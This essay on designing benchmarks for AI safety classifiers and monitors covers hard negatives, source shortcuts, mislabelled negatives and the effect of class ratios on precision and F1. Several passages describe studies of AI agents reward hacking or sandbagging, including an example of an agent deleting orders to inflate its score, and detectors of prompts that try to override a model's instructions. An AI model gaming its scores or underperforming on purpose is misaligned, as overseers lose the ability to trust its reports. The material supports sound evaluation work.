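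If the running example's odds ratio of 171 were three times too high, the correct value would be 57. With recall still at 90%, the false positive rate would then be about 14% instead of 5%. In practice, some of the error would probably be in recall, since severe cases are easier to detect.

The effect doesn't appear everywhere. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Medical Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence for Osteonecrosis*, a meta-analysis of AI systems that detect dying bone in the hip, found the reverse. The pooled odds ratio was 111 in eight studies with healthy controls and 423 in four studies that used patients with other diseases. The two groups of studies tested different systems on different patients, so the type of control may not explain the difference. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* reports that excluding four studies with overt control groups did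 not materially change the results. But only five studies remained, and the interval for recall ran from 59% to 92%, so a substantial effect is still possible.

*Case-control and two-gate designs in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Rutjes, 2005) argues that easy controls may be an advantage early in the investigation of a new test, but that a study of the test's overall clinical performance should closely resemble one that enrolls patients as they arrive. The same reasoning seems to apply to classifiers. If a self-harm classifier can't tell its positives from small talk, there is little point in running a harder test.

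### Hard negatives and ordinary traffic

The hardest negatives for a reward-hacking monitor are often honest failures. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) built a task in which an agent has to match orders with delivery records and sees a score based on the share of orders marked complete. In one illustration with six orders, an honest agent processes all of them, makes mistakes in three and marks all six complete. A cheating agent processes three correctly and removes the other three from the list. Both see a perfect score, though each processed only three orders correctly. To label such runs, Kezendirane replayed the agent's actions and undid the suspected manipulation to see whether the score would fall.

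The main test had 14 runs with attempted cheating, 35 honest failures and 9 honest successes. A small Llama 3.1 8B monitor caught 13 of the 14 attempts with one prompt but also flagged 20 of the honest failures. With another prompt, it flagged no honest failures but caught only 4 attempts. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite caught 9 attempts with that second prompt and flagged 1 honest failure. Its AUROC was 0.80 (interval 0.66 to 0.93) when the negatives were failures whose score exceeded their real progress.

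The small monitor's false alarms were largely indiscriminate. With the first prompt, it flagged 4 of the 9 honest successes as well as honest failures. In a later study with 162 honest failures and 113 honest successes, Kezendirane found that it flagged failures only modestly more often than successes. Nearly all the failures it flagged had a score below their real progress, so they didn't look like successful cheating. A test with honest failures as its only negatives would not have shown that the monitor also flags successes, and readers could easily have concluded that it confuses failure with cheating.

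Some benchmarks grade their hard negatives by how closely they resemble positives. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested safety classifiers on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that contain one, two or three words typical of attempts to override a model's instructions. IBM's Granite classifier flagged 2 of the 113 prompts with one such word (1.77%) and 12 of the 113 with three (10.62%). Another classifier, LLaDA-Guard, flagged none at any level. Separate rates for each level help show what triggers false positives, which a single rate for all hard negatives would not.

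Hard negatives that the builder writes or selects may differ from those that occur naturally. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) retrained two detectors after adding 419 curated benign prompts with security-related language to their training data. This nearly eliminated false positives on test prompts of the same curated kind, but most false positives on 872 hard negatives from external sources remained. Increasing the curated training prompts from 100 to 419 didn't extend the benefit to the external prompts. If the benchmark had contained only curated hard negatives, retraining would have appeared to nearly eliminate false positives on hard negatives in general.

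Conversely, a test made only of hard negatives makes a classifier look much worse than it would on ordinary traffic. *MultiTurnPSB* (2026) compared two medical safety classifiers using 100 XSTest prompts, which are safe questions written to sound unsafe, as the only negatives. It interpreted the resulting false positive rates of 16% and 45% as the share of legitimate queries that a deployed system would flag.

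Suppose again that the self-harm classifier flags 41% of supportive conversations about self-harm and 1% of everything else. If 1 conversation in 200 is one of these supportive conversations, the false positive rate on traffic is 0.005 × 41% + 0.995 × 1% = 1.2%. A test with only hard negatives would give 41%, about 34 times the rate on traffic.

Testing only on ordinary traffic, on the other hand, yields too few supportive conversations to reveal that the classifier fails on them. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would contain about five. Those failures may matter a lot even if they barely affect the average, because the people in these conversations may be the ones who most need a reply. Kramár and colleagues avoid choosing between the two pools by reporting a separate rate for each.

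### When the source reveals the label

A builder who lacks suitable negatives may take them from another dataset. Datasets differ in format, length, topic and style, so a classifier can separate positives from negatives by recognising which dataset each example came from.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, studied this problem in detectors of malicious prompts. The benchmark combines about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. After Fomin merged two closely related datasets, six of the resulting 17 contained only malicious prompts, five contained only benign ones, and six contained both. In the 11 single-class datasets, the source alone determines the label.

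Fomin trained a simple probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and first tested it with ordinary cross-validation, which splits the prompts at random into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth. Prompts from every dataset therefore appear in both the training and test sets. The AUROC was 0.996. Fomin then trained the probe on all datasets but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. The pooled AUROC fell to 0.912, meaning that the share of positive-negative pairs the probe ranked wrongly rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. With three other language models, AUROC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

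The datasets were easy to tell apart. A classifier trained to identify a prompt's source dataset was right 96.6% of the time using features extracted from the model's activations, and 89.1% of the time using the same raw activations as the main probe.

The gap persists on datasets that contain both classes, so single-class datasets aren't the whole problem. Fomin measured it on five mixed datasets, after excluding a sixth that was 95% malicious. The weighted average gap was 12.5 points, with a range of 3.4 to 22.2. Because this is an average over datasets, it isn't directly comparable with the 8.4-point drop in pooled AUROC. Even a mixed dataset can have its own regularities within each class, such as a typical way of phrasing malicious requests.

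Fomin doesn't claim that source shortcuts cause the gap. Removing 14 features that looked like shortcuts changed the pooled AUROC by only 0.1 point, perhaps because other features carried the same information. Seven standard methods for making classifiers less dependent on the source changed accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. Part of the gap may exist because a new dataset contains kinds of malicious prompts that the probe has never seen. That would be a real weakness of the probe, and cross-validation would hide it too.

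False positive rates also varied widely across the benign datasets. At a threshold of 0.5, the rate was 0.4% on Dolly, a set of general instructions, and 17.4% on emails from Enron. These figures come from different probes, each trained without the dataset it was tested on. The rate over all five benign datasets was 6.8%, or 3.4% if the emails are excluded.

The danger is greater for probes and other trained classifiers, because a prompted classifier doesn't learn from the benchmark's labels and so can't pick up source cues in this way. However, Fomin found that a prompted classifier's error rates depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. Source cues can arise even when a builder takes care to avoid them. In MALT, all 1,505 prompted runs come from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but none of the 1,014 reviewed benign runs do. A probe trained on these runs could learn to detect Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead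 of detecting sandbagging.

Reward hacking has an even simpler cue, the absence of a visible reasoning trace. According to METR's table, 53 of the 98 reward-hacking runs lack one, compared with 2 of the 1,014 reviewed benign runs. A rule that flagged every such transcript would catch 54% of the reward hacking with a false positive rate of 0.2%, without using any information about what the agent did. METR's monitors probably don't rely on this cue, because they weren't trained on the dataset and hiding the reasoning from them made little difference for reward hacking, although METR had few runs for that comparison. Someone who wanted better-matched negatives for the prompted runs could start by checking the 1,801 presumed negatives from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

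### Comparing examples within a source

Pooling several sources can inflate AUROC even when each source contains both classes. Suppose source A has 90 positives and 10 negatives, and source B has 10 positives and 90 negatives. A detector gives every example from A a score of 1 and every example from B a score of 0. Its AUROC is 0.5 within each source, no better than chance, but 0.90 over the pooled examples, because most positive-negative pairs consist of a positive from A and a negative from B.

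Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) warn about such comparisons in *RH-Detect*, their benchmark, which combines material on reward hacking from eleven public datasets. Where a hacking example had no clean counterpart, they added one from the same task or source if they could. They tested six language models on examples from six of the sources and reported both the pooled AUROC and the average of the per-source AUROCs. The pooled figure was higher for Qwen 3.5 Flash (0.962 against 0.943) but lower for GPT-5 Nano (0.817 against 0.857). Pooling can lower a detector's AUROC if its scores are generally higher on one source than on another, because negatives from the first source may then score above positives from the second.

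On MALT and TRACE, the two sources with long transcripts of agents using tools, the four strongest models with full results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate than on the other sources, a larger difference than either average shows. Quan and colleagues caution that the sources differ in many ways, including length, type of task and how the labels were checked, so the result doesn't show that tool use itself makes detection harder.

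*hacktrace* (2026) narrows the comparison further, to runs on the same programming problem. Its main score is the plain mean of per-problem AUROCs, which measure how well a monitor ranks runs with reward hacking above runs without it. A monitor therefore can't raise its score by recognising which problems tend to attract cheating. Problems with only one kind of run are excluded, which left 239 of the 315 test problems. A builder with 40 positives could lose a similar share, and the loss would matter more in such a small set, so it may be better to look for a matching negative for each positive before the test than to discard unmatched positives afterwards.

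### Artificial negatives

Builders can also make negatives by rearranging existing text. In *Little Brains, Big Feats*, Baturova, Bruches and colleagues (2026) wanted to know which language models could reliably judge answers to questions. Their positives paired correct answers with the original questions and source passages. For the negatives, they combined a question from one dataset with an answer from a second, a reference answer from a third and a passage from a fourth.

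Twelve models judged the results, and their F1 scores ranged from 0.94 to 1.00. Eight of them scored 1.00, including both GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini. The test was too easy to separate them because its wrong answers were about a different topic, whereas a real wrong answer usually addresses the question but gets a name, date or step of reasoning wrong. The paper itself describes the negatives as clearly incorrect. Such a test can rule out a judge that doesn't work at all, but it is weak evidence of whether a judge will notice the mistakes that language models actually make. Baturova and colleagues also measured agreement between the judges, but used the same easy examples.

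A more realistic pair of answers can still contain a shortcut. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) examined six benchmarks for detecting hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact. Four of the benchmarks put both a correct and a hallucinated answer into the prompt, so a detector could exploit differences in wording.

To measure how much the wording reveals, they built a baseline that only compares the words in the hallucinated answer with those in the reference answer, without access to the activations of the model whose hallucinations it is supposed to detect. On HaluEval, one of the four benchmarks, the baseline reached an AUROC of 0.98, and their own probe, DRIFT, reached 0.96. When they retested DRIFT on HaluEval questions with answers that the model had written freely, its AUROC dropped to 0.62.

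Many of the established methods that Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested scored close to 0.5 on HaluEval despite the shortcut. One of them, the probe SAPLMA, scored 0.54 there but 0.91 on HaluBench, where the prompt doesn't contain the answers. A developer comparing SAPLMA with DRIFT on HaluEval alone would have found DRIFT far better, although the two were practically equal on HaluBench.

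## Positives hidden among the negatives

Unlike in the running example so far, benchmark builders often treat an example as negative when nobody has checked it for the category. Some of these presumed negatives are positives, and when the classifier correctly flags one, the benchmark counts a false positive. This usually makes a good classifier look worse, whereas most of the biases described above make a classifier look better.

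### How they get into the pool

Some hidden positives come from collections that record only one label per example. Suppose a conversation contains both hate speech and encouragement of self-harm, but the annotator records only the hate speech. In a 1-vs-all test for self-harm, this conversation becomes a negative.

In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) relabelled 32,460 conversations from nine safety datasets and found that 35% of the unsafe ones belonged to more than one of their 15 categories. Suppose each of these conversations had one recorded label and one missing label, with the missing labels spread evenly over the other 14 categories. In an average category's test, about 2.5% of the negatives taken from other categories would then be hidden positives. The share would probably be higher among negatives from closely related categories.

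Other presumed negatives come from pools too large to read. In MS MARCO, a collection of search queries and text passages from outside safety research, assessors looked at a few passages per query and marked the relevant ones. Researchers who train search models treat the remaining passages as irrelevant. METR's 8,229 unreviewed agent runs are presumed negatives for the same reason.

### The effect on the false positive rate

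Let h be the share of hidden positives in the negative pool, t the share of them that the classifier flags, and f its true false positive rate. The measured false positive rate is then

h·t + (1 − h)·f.

Suppose the self-harm test has 4,000 presumed negatives, of which 1% are hidden positives, and the classifier catches 90% of these, the same rate as for known positives. It flags 36 of the 40 hidden positives and 198 (5%) of the 3,960 real negatives. The measured false positive rate is then 234/4,000 = 5.85% instead of 5%, a difference that hardly matters.

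If the true false-positive rate is 0.1%, the classifier flags only about 4 real negatives but still flags the 36 hidden positives. The measured rate is then about 1%, ten times too high, and nine out of ten apparent false positives are correct detections.

The error is h·(t − f), so it inflates the measured rate for any classifier that flags positives more often than negatives, and it grows with recall. A classifier with the same true false-positive rate of 0.1% but a recall of only 50% would have a measured rate of 0.6%, so it would appear to raise fewer false alarms than the better classifier.

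Increasing the pool to 40,000 presumed negatives would narrow the confidence interval, but the measured rate would still be about 1%. Correcting for h, the share of hidden positives, is also difficult when f, the true false positive rate, is small. If the measured rate is 1% and recall is 90%, a hidden share of 0.5% implies a true rate of 0.55%, while a hidden share of 1.1% implies 0.01%. A builder who wants to claim a false positive rate of 0.1% therefore needs labels with an error rate well below 0.1%. Even random traffic isn't clean enough in the running example, where 1 in 1,000 conversations is positive and a true rate of 0.1% would be measured as 0.19%.

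Measured precision can also fall sharply. With 40 known positives, 4,000 presumed negatives and an actual false positive rate of 0.1%, the classifier makes about 76 flags, of which 72 are correct. The benchmark counts only 36 of these as correct, so measured precision is 47% instead of 95%. AUROC barely changes. A hidden positive ranks below a known one about half the time, so if 1% of the presumed negatives were hidden positives, an AUROC of 0.99 would drop to 0.985.

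This assumes that the hidden positives are as easy to catch as the known ones. If a keyword search or a similar model missed them, the classifier may miss them too. If it catches only 4 of the 40, the measured false positive rate is about 0.2%, fairly close to the true 0.1%, but true recall is 40/80, or 50%, instead of the reported 90%.

### How many positives are hidden

METR estimates that 6% of its unreviewed runs, or roughly 490, are mislabelled. The estimate is rough because it is based on the runs that people did review, and METR warns of biases in which runs they read. If every error hid an instance of the behaviour under test, a monitor with an actual false positive rate of 5% and a recall of 0.87 would have a measured false positive rate of 9.9%. The effect on any one category would be smaller, because the hidden behaviours would be of several kinds.

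Leaving these runs out of the monitors' scores avoided the problem but made the pool much smaller. The 1,014 reviewed negatives are enough to measure a false positive rate of around 5%, but too few to measure a very low one. A monitor that flagged none of them could still have a true rate of almost 0.4%, the upper end of the Wilson interval.

Even examples that people have checked can contain many unlabelled positives if the behaviour is easy to overlook. RAGTruth is a benchmark of hallucinations in answers that a language model bases on retrieved documents. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a re-annotation of 408 RAGTruth examples in which two independent annotators raised the number of marked hallucinations from 86 to 865. One answer can contain several hallucinations, so the number of affected answers may have grown less sharply. Yu and colleagues then re-annotated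 2,675 examples themselves and found "1.68× more hallucination cases" than in the original labels.

Hidden positives may be especially common among hard negatives, which are chosen because they resemble positives. *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance* (Thakur, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used two language models to recheck passages chosen this way. In MS MARCO, more than half of the queries had at least one relevant passage among their 25 or so negatives, so at least 2% of these negatives were mislabelled. In SciDocsRR, a collection about scientific papers, only about 3% of queries were affected.

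These are training data, and the counts depend on the models' judgement. But when Thakur and colleagues relabelled the passages as relevant and retrained two search models, both improved slightly on standard tests, which suggests that many of the new labels were right. Hard negatives added to a detection benchmark probably contain more hidden positives than ordinary traffic does.

### Checking each category separately

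Image researchers faced the same problem with LVIS, a dataset for testing whether models can find and outline objects from more than 1,000 categories. Checking 164,000 images for 1,000 categories would take 164 million judgements. But if the labels are incomplete, a correct detection can count as a false positive. For example, this happens when a model reports a deer and annotators have labelled the toy deer in the image only as a toy.

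*LVIS* (Gupta, Dollár and Girshick, 2019) gives each category its own small test set. This consists of a positive set, in which annotators have tried to mark every object of that category, and a negative set, in which they have confirmed that there are none. For example, the benchmark scores a model's deer detections only on the images in the two deer sets. The model isn't given the list of images that count for each category, so it has to look for every category in every image.

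To build a negative set, Gupta and colleagues drew random images from outside the positive set and asked up to five annotators whether the category appeared. They rejected an image if any annotator said yes, and stopped when the set reached 1% of the dataset. Annotators also noted when a positive image still had unmarked objects of the category, which happened in about 9% of cases. On those images the benchmark measures recall but doesn't count false positives.

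Three existing models had average precision scores within one point of their scores on COCO, an older dataset whose annotators looked for all 80 categories in every image. So checking each image for only some of the categories doesn't seem to have distorted the scores much.

The same design would suit a text benchmark. With 14,000 conversations and 20 categories, a full check would take 280,000 judgements, but checking 400 negatives per category would take 8,000. However, rejecting an image after a single "yes" probably removes some difficult negatives along with the hidden positives. For self-harm, the same rule might remove the supportive conversations that a classifier is most likely to flag by mistake.

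Mo and colleagues instead checked every conversation for every category, using three language models from different companies. They accepted a label only if all three models agreed on whether the conversation was safe and on which categories it violated. The models agreed on 20,133 conversations, and human annotators decided the remaining 12,327. This is much cheaper than having people read everything, but if all three models missed the same category and agreed on the rest, no person would review the conversation.

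### Rechecking only what the classifier flagged

A faster repair is to reread only the negatives that the classifier flagged. In the example with 4,000 presumed negatives and a true false positive rate of 5%, a reviewer reads the 234 flagged conversations, finds the 36 hidden positives and moves them to the positives. The measured false positive rate falls to the correct 5%. But the 4 hidden positives that the classifier missed stay among the negatives, where they count as true negatives. The benchmark now has 76 positives, of which the classifier caught 72, so measured recall rises to 95% although true recall is 90%.

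The repair also favours the classifier whose flags the reviewer read. Suppose a second classifier has the same true recall and false positive rate but makes its errors independently. It would catch about 90% of the 36 newly found positives, so its measured recall would stay at 90%, five points below the first classifier's, even though the two are equally good.

Deleting the 36 conversations from the test, instead of moving them, removes this difference in recall but doesn't make the false positive rates fair. If both classifiers had a true rate of 0.1%, the first would now have a measured rate of 0.1% and the rival 0.19%, because nobody checked the hidden positives that only the rival caught. Rereading the conversations that either classifier flagged would fix that comparison. Positives that both missed would still be hidden, and finding them requires reading a sample of unflagged negatives.

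*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from Astroware AI, describes such a repair. The company reviewed 1,420 apparent errors of its prompt classifiers against its own written policy and concluded that the benchmark label was wrong in 51.5% of them. Correcting those labels raised the smaller classifier's F1 from 0.909 to 0.953. The report calls the corrected figures conservative because unreviewed and ambiguous cases still count as errors. But the review covered only apparent errors, so cases where the classifier and the benchmark made the same mistake still count as successes. The report gives no corrected scores for rival classifiers, but this doesn't affect its ranking, which uses the original labels.

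The review also suggests that hidden positives can be rare, since only 3% of the reviewed false positives were really harmful prompts. If the classifier's recall on hidden positives is about 90%, roughly 0.1% of the negatives were hidden positives. That is negligible next to the classifier's measured false positive rate of 4.3%, but it would nearly double a rate of 0.1%. The more common mistake was labeling harmless prompts as harmful. The company considered 77% of the apparent misses harmless, including a request for 20 paraphrases of "I hate you".

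*GLiGuard* (2026), which presents another safety classifier, reports that a notable portion of the classifier's false positives had debatable labels, and infers that the actual false positive rate is lower than measured. This is plausible, but a debatable label isn't necessarily wrong, and the paper gives no count comparable to the 3%.

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) collected 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks that test whether a document supports a statement. They used four language models to find doubtful labels. People then reviewed the 344 examples in which at least one model disagreed with the label and its reasoning passed three further model checks. The reviewers judged 117 labels wrong and 159 ambiguous. Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous examples, and left the four models out of the ranking to avoid favouring them. Among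 the remaining nine systems, the small specialised model MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth.

That precaution may not be enough, because similar models stayed in the ranking. An example could be removed as ambiguous only if one of the four models had contradicted its label, and a similar model would probably contradict it too. On the removed examples, OpenAI's o1 had a macro-averaged F1 of 9.4 out of 100, compared with 30.9 for MiniCheck, so removing them helped o1 more. Some of MiniCheck's fall may therefore be due to how the examples were selected rather than to better labels.

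### When a model supplies the labels

If a language model labels the whole benchmark, its mistakes can flatter a classifier that makes the same ones. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, measured this on a benchmark whose labels come from the votes of several human annotators. They scored the same detectors against the human labels and against deliberately worse ones:

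| Detector | F1, human labels | F1, 15% of labels flipped at random | F1, labels from a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model with a few examples | 0.692 | 0.613 | 0.929 |
| Prompted model with an optimised prompt | 0.670 | 0.607 | 0.912 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 0.663 | 0.620 | 0.708 |

Random errors made every detector look worse, but the language model's labels made them all look better, even though those labels agreed with the human labels only 74.9% of the time. The gain was largest for the two prompted detectors, which work in much the same way as the model that supplied the labels. Positives mislabeled as negatives do little harm to a detector's score if the detector also misses them.

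Some labelling procedures recheck only the examples first labelled positive. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) rechecks answers that a language model first judged hallucinated, and discards those that then seem factual. It doesn't recheck answers that the model first accepted, so any hallucinations among them remain as negatives. The labels agreed with human ones for 95.3% of 1,853 test answers, which excludes the 147 discarded answers.

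A model can also apply a different definition from the benchmark's. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri et al., 2026) compares automated labels with human ones on 900 answers to factual questions. Many automated methods treat anything missing from the short reference answer as a hallucination. If the reference is "Paris" and the answer is "Paris, on the Seine", they may label the correct answer as a positive, and a detector that correctly doesn't flag it is scored as having missed one. Prompting the judging model to look for factual errors instead brought its labels closer to the human ones for most combinations of judging and answering model. A benchmark builder who uses a model to find hidden positives could therefore remove some from the negatives but, if the model applies the wrong definition, also mislabel true negatives as positives.

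## How the ratio of negatives to positives changes the scores

After choosing a pool and removing its hidden positives, a builder must then decide how many negatives to draw. In the running example, the classifier catches 90% of positives and wrongly flags 5% of negatives at any ratio of negatives to positives. But its precision falls from 95% with one negative per positive to 2% at the ratio found in real traffic.

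### Precision at any ratio

Let π be the prevalence in the test, t the recall and f the false positive rate. Out of N examples, πN are positives, and the classifier flags πtN of them. The other (1 − π)N are negatives, and it flags (1 − π)fN of those. Precision is the correct flags divided by all flags:

precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

With k negatives per positive, precision simplifies to t / (t + kf). Williams substitutes this expression into F1 and gets 2t / (t + 1 + kf). Adding negatives increases kf and leaves t unchanged, so both scores can only fall.

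The table applies these formulas to the 40 positives of the running example, of which the classifier catches 36.

| Ratio | Negatives | False positives | Precision | F1 | Accuracy | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 40 | 2 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 92.5% | 0.67 |
| 1:10 | 400 | 20 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 94.5% | 0.17 |
| 1:100 | 4,000 | 200 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 95.0% | 0.02 |
| 1:999 (1 in 1,000) | 39,960 | 1,998 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 95.0% | 0.002 |

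The last column is a useful baseline. On a balanced test, a classifier that flags everything has an F1 of 0.67. A classifier that catches half the positives and never raises a false alarm has the same F1, although most developers would find it far more useful.

Accuracy has the opposite problem, because it rewards a classifier that never flags anything. Such a classifier is right 50% of the time at 1:1, 99% at 1:100 and 99.9% at 1 in 1,000, so it is more accurate than the running example's classifier in the last two rows. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (Brabec and Machlica, 2018) mentions several papers that proposed a method less accurate than never flagging anything. It also cites a survey in which 201 of 517 papers on imbalanced problems used accuracy as a measure.

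### What random thinning leaves unchanged

Suppose the builder has 4,000 negatives and keeps a random 400. Recall stays the same because the positives haven't changed. The false positive rate and AUROC keep the same expected values but become noisier. Precision rises from 0.15 to 0.64 on average, F1 rises from 0.26 to 0.75, and accuracy and average precision change too.

*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) compares one classifier's scores on two test sets. The first has 100 positives and 100 negatives, and the second has the same positives and 1,900 negatives. The ROC curve (recall against the false positive rate) is identical for both, but average precision drops from 0.918 on the first to 0.463 on the second, and precision at a fixed threshold drops from 94.4% to 47.2%.

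A useless classifier's average precision also changes with the ratio, since it roughly equals the prevalence of positives. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) calculates that a random ranking has an expected average precision of 0.512 on a balanced set of 200 examples and 0.011 on a set of 10,000 with 1% positives. An average precision of 0.30 is therefore worse than chance on the balanced set but far better than chance on the larger one.

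In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) tried three ways to remove this effect: subtracting the random baseline, dividing by it, and rescaling the score to run from the baseline to 1. The corrected scores still changed with the ratio, by an amount that depended on the classifier. The Matthews correlation coefficient, a correlation between true and predicted labels that some researchers recommend for imbalanced data, also changed with the ratio in their tests.

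### Correcting precision without discarding negatives

Precision itself is easy to correct. If the prevalence is p_test in the test and p_real in traffic, and TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives in the test, Brabec and Machlica give

adjusted precision = (p_real/p_test)·TP / [(p_real/p_test)·TP + ((1 − p_real)/(1 − p_test))·FP].

For the balanced test, the first term is (0.001/0.5) × 36 = 0.072 and the second is (0.999/0.5) × 2 = 3.996. Adjusted precision is 0.072/4.068, or 1.8%, which matches the last row of the table.

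That figure rests on two false positives among 40 negatives. The interval for the false-positive rate is about 1% to 17%, so precision in traffic could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 6%. A reviewer would have to read between 15 and 180 false alarms for each real case, and the staffing needed would vary widely across that range.

The correction also assumes that the classifier flags the same share of negatives in the test as in traffic. The earlier classifier, which flags 41% of supportive conversations about self-harm, has a false positive rate of 1.2% on all traffic, so its precision there is about 7%. A builder who tested it only on supportive conversations and then applied the formula would calculate a precision of 0.2%.

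Instead of using the formula, researchers can remove examples from the test set until it matches the real ratio. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2019) did this for malware. According to Brabec and colleagues, it raised the problem that results in security research often can't be reproduced in practice, partly because test sets contain a different share of malware than occurs in practice.

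Brabec and colleagues think this is a mistake because it throws away information about the false positive rate. They tested an existing image classifier on detecting agama lizards, which appear in 1 in 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. To estimate performance at 1 in 100, they reduced the set to 5,000 images in 30 different random draws. The resulting precision-recall curves varied widely around the curve they calculated by applying the formula to all the images.

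This is a change from the 2018 paper, which advised making the test set resemble the true distribution as closely as possible. The later advice seems better for small categories, because a builder with 40 positives and only 4,000 negatives would have to discard 36 of the positives to match a prevalence of 1 in 1,000.

### When the better classifier depends on the ratio

Brabec and colleagues show that changing the ratio of negatives to positives can change which of two classifiers scores higher, both on F1 and on the area under the precision-recall curve. So even when classifiers are scored on the same test, their ranking may not hold at a different ratio.

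Suppose a second self-harm classifier is more cautious. It catches 28 of the 40 positives (70%) and wrongly flags 1% of negatives.

| Ratio | F1, original classifier (90% recall, 5% false positives) | F1, cautious rival (70% recall, 1% false positives) |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| 1:10 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 1:100 | 0.26 | 0.52 |

The two classifiers have the same F1 at about 7.7 negatives per positive. The original scores higher with 5 and the rival scores higher with 10, so a developer can pick the ratio that favors the one they prefer. Brabec and colleagues warn about this kind of cherry-picking and suggest plotting F1 against prevalence instead of reporting it at one ratio.

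The precision ranking never flips in this way. At a given ratio, a classifier's precision depends only on f/t, the number of negatives flagged per positive caught when both groups are the same size. The rival has the lower f/t, so it has higher precision at every ratio. The F1 ranking flips because F1 also depends on recall, and the ratio determines how much a difference in recall can make up for extra false alarms.

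Such a flip often reveals little about the classifiers themselves. If the original classifier outputs scores, a stricter threshold might give it the same 70% recall and 1% false positive rate. A flip in average precision is more informative because that measure covers all thresholds. It can happen only if the ROC curves cross, so that one classifier is better at low false positive rates and the other at high ones. If they don't cross, the classifier with higher recall at every false positive rate also has the better precision-recall curve at every ratio.

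Tests of recommender systems have had a related problem. To save computation, many researchers ranked the item a user actually chose against about 100 randomly sampled items instead of the whole catalogue. Krichene and Rendle showed in *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation* (2020) that this can reverse the order of two systems. Suppose the catalogue has 10,000 other items, and a system succeeds when it ranks the chosen item in the top 10. One system always ranks it 100th, so it never succeeds. Another ranks it first 20% of the time and around 5,000th otherwise, so it succeeds 20% of the time. Against 100 sampled items, the first system usually ranks about one item above the chosen one and succeeds almost every time, while the second still succeeds only 20% of the time.

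### Categories with different ratios

Building all the per-category tests from one collection usually gives each category a different ratio of negatives to positives, because rare categories have fewer positives but about as many negatives. F1 scores then aren't comparable across categories.

Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) assembled 35,938 safe texts, 591 texts with health misinformation and 173 about suicide and self-harm in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*. A classifier with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate on both categories would have an F1 of 0.36 for health misinformation, which has 61 safe texts for every positive, and 0.15 for self-harm, which has 208. A reader would probably conclude that the classifier is worse at detecting self-harm. Harsh and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting only recall for each category.

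A macro average of such F1 scores depends on the sizes of the categories as well as the classifier's quality. Adding 400 more self-harm positives of the same difficulty would raise the self-harm score from 0.15 to about 0.36 and the average of the two categories from 0.26 to 0.36, with no change to the classifier. One model can therefore get very different macro averages on two benchmarks with the same categories.

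Williams describes a remedy for this problem that Hoiem and colleagues proposed in 2012 for an object detection dataset with 20 kinds of object. They calculated precision for each kind as if all 20 had the same ratio of negatives to positives, based on the average share of positives across them. The precision formula allows this adjustment without discarding any examples.

Using a standard ratio for every category makes it possible to compare how well the classifier separates positives from negatives in each one. It doesn't give the precision that reviewers will see, because prevalence in real traffic differs by category. A developer staffing a review team needs to use each category's own prevalence instead.

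### How many negatives to include

The builder can recalculate precision for any ratio, so the benchmark doesn't need to match the ratio in traffic. The right number of negatives depends on which score needs a small margin of error.

Adding negatives soon does little to reduce the standard error of an average score such as AUROC, because the error from having only 40 positives remains. For the running example's yes/no answers, AUROC is (1 + t − f)/2. Its standard error is about 0.029 with 40 negatives, 0.025 with 160 and 0.024 with 400, and no number of negatives can bring it below 0.0237. Finding 40 more positives would help much more.

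Epidemiologists have long had a similar rule for studies that compare people who have a disease (cases) with people who don't (controls). In the standard calculation, k controls per case give k/(k + 1) of the statistical efficiency of unlimited controls, which is 50% for one control, 80% for four and 83% for five. *Application of the matched nested case-control design to the secondary analysis* puts the gain from a fifth control at only 4%.

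The rule has exceptions. Katki, Berndt and colleagues (2023) point out in *Increase in power by obtaining 10 or more controls per case* that the rule assumes the usual significance level of 0.05. They calculate that extra controls add more power at the much stricter levels used in studies that test thousands or millions of associations. The case-control paper gives a second exception, which is closer to detection. More than four controls per case can be worthwhile if fewer than 10% of controls have had the exposure under study. In a detection benchmark, the flag takes the place of the exposure, and a good classifier flags far fewer than 10% of negatives.

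Some scores depend on the relative error in the false positive rate. An error of 0.1 percentage points hardly changes AUROC, but if the true rate is 0.1%, it can double the estimated number of false alarms or reduce it to zero. A benchmark builder therefore needs many negatives to measure a low rate, regardless of the number of positives.

If a classifier flags none of n negatives, the one-sided 95% upper limit on its false positive rate is about 3/n, slightly lower than the upper end of a Wilson interval. Flagging none of 400 negatives therefore rules out only rates above about 0.75%. The next table gives the numbers for several target rates, and the precision a classifier with 90% recall would have in traffic where 1 conversation in 1,000 is positive.

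| False positive rate | Precision in traffic | Negatives needed to rule out a higher rate, if none is flagged | Negatives needed to expect 10 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.8% | 60 | 200 |
| 1% | 8% | 300 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 47% | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 90% | 30,000 | 100,000 |

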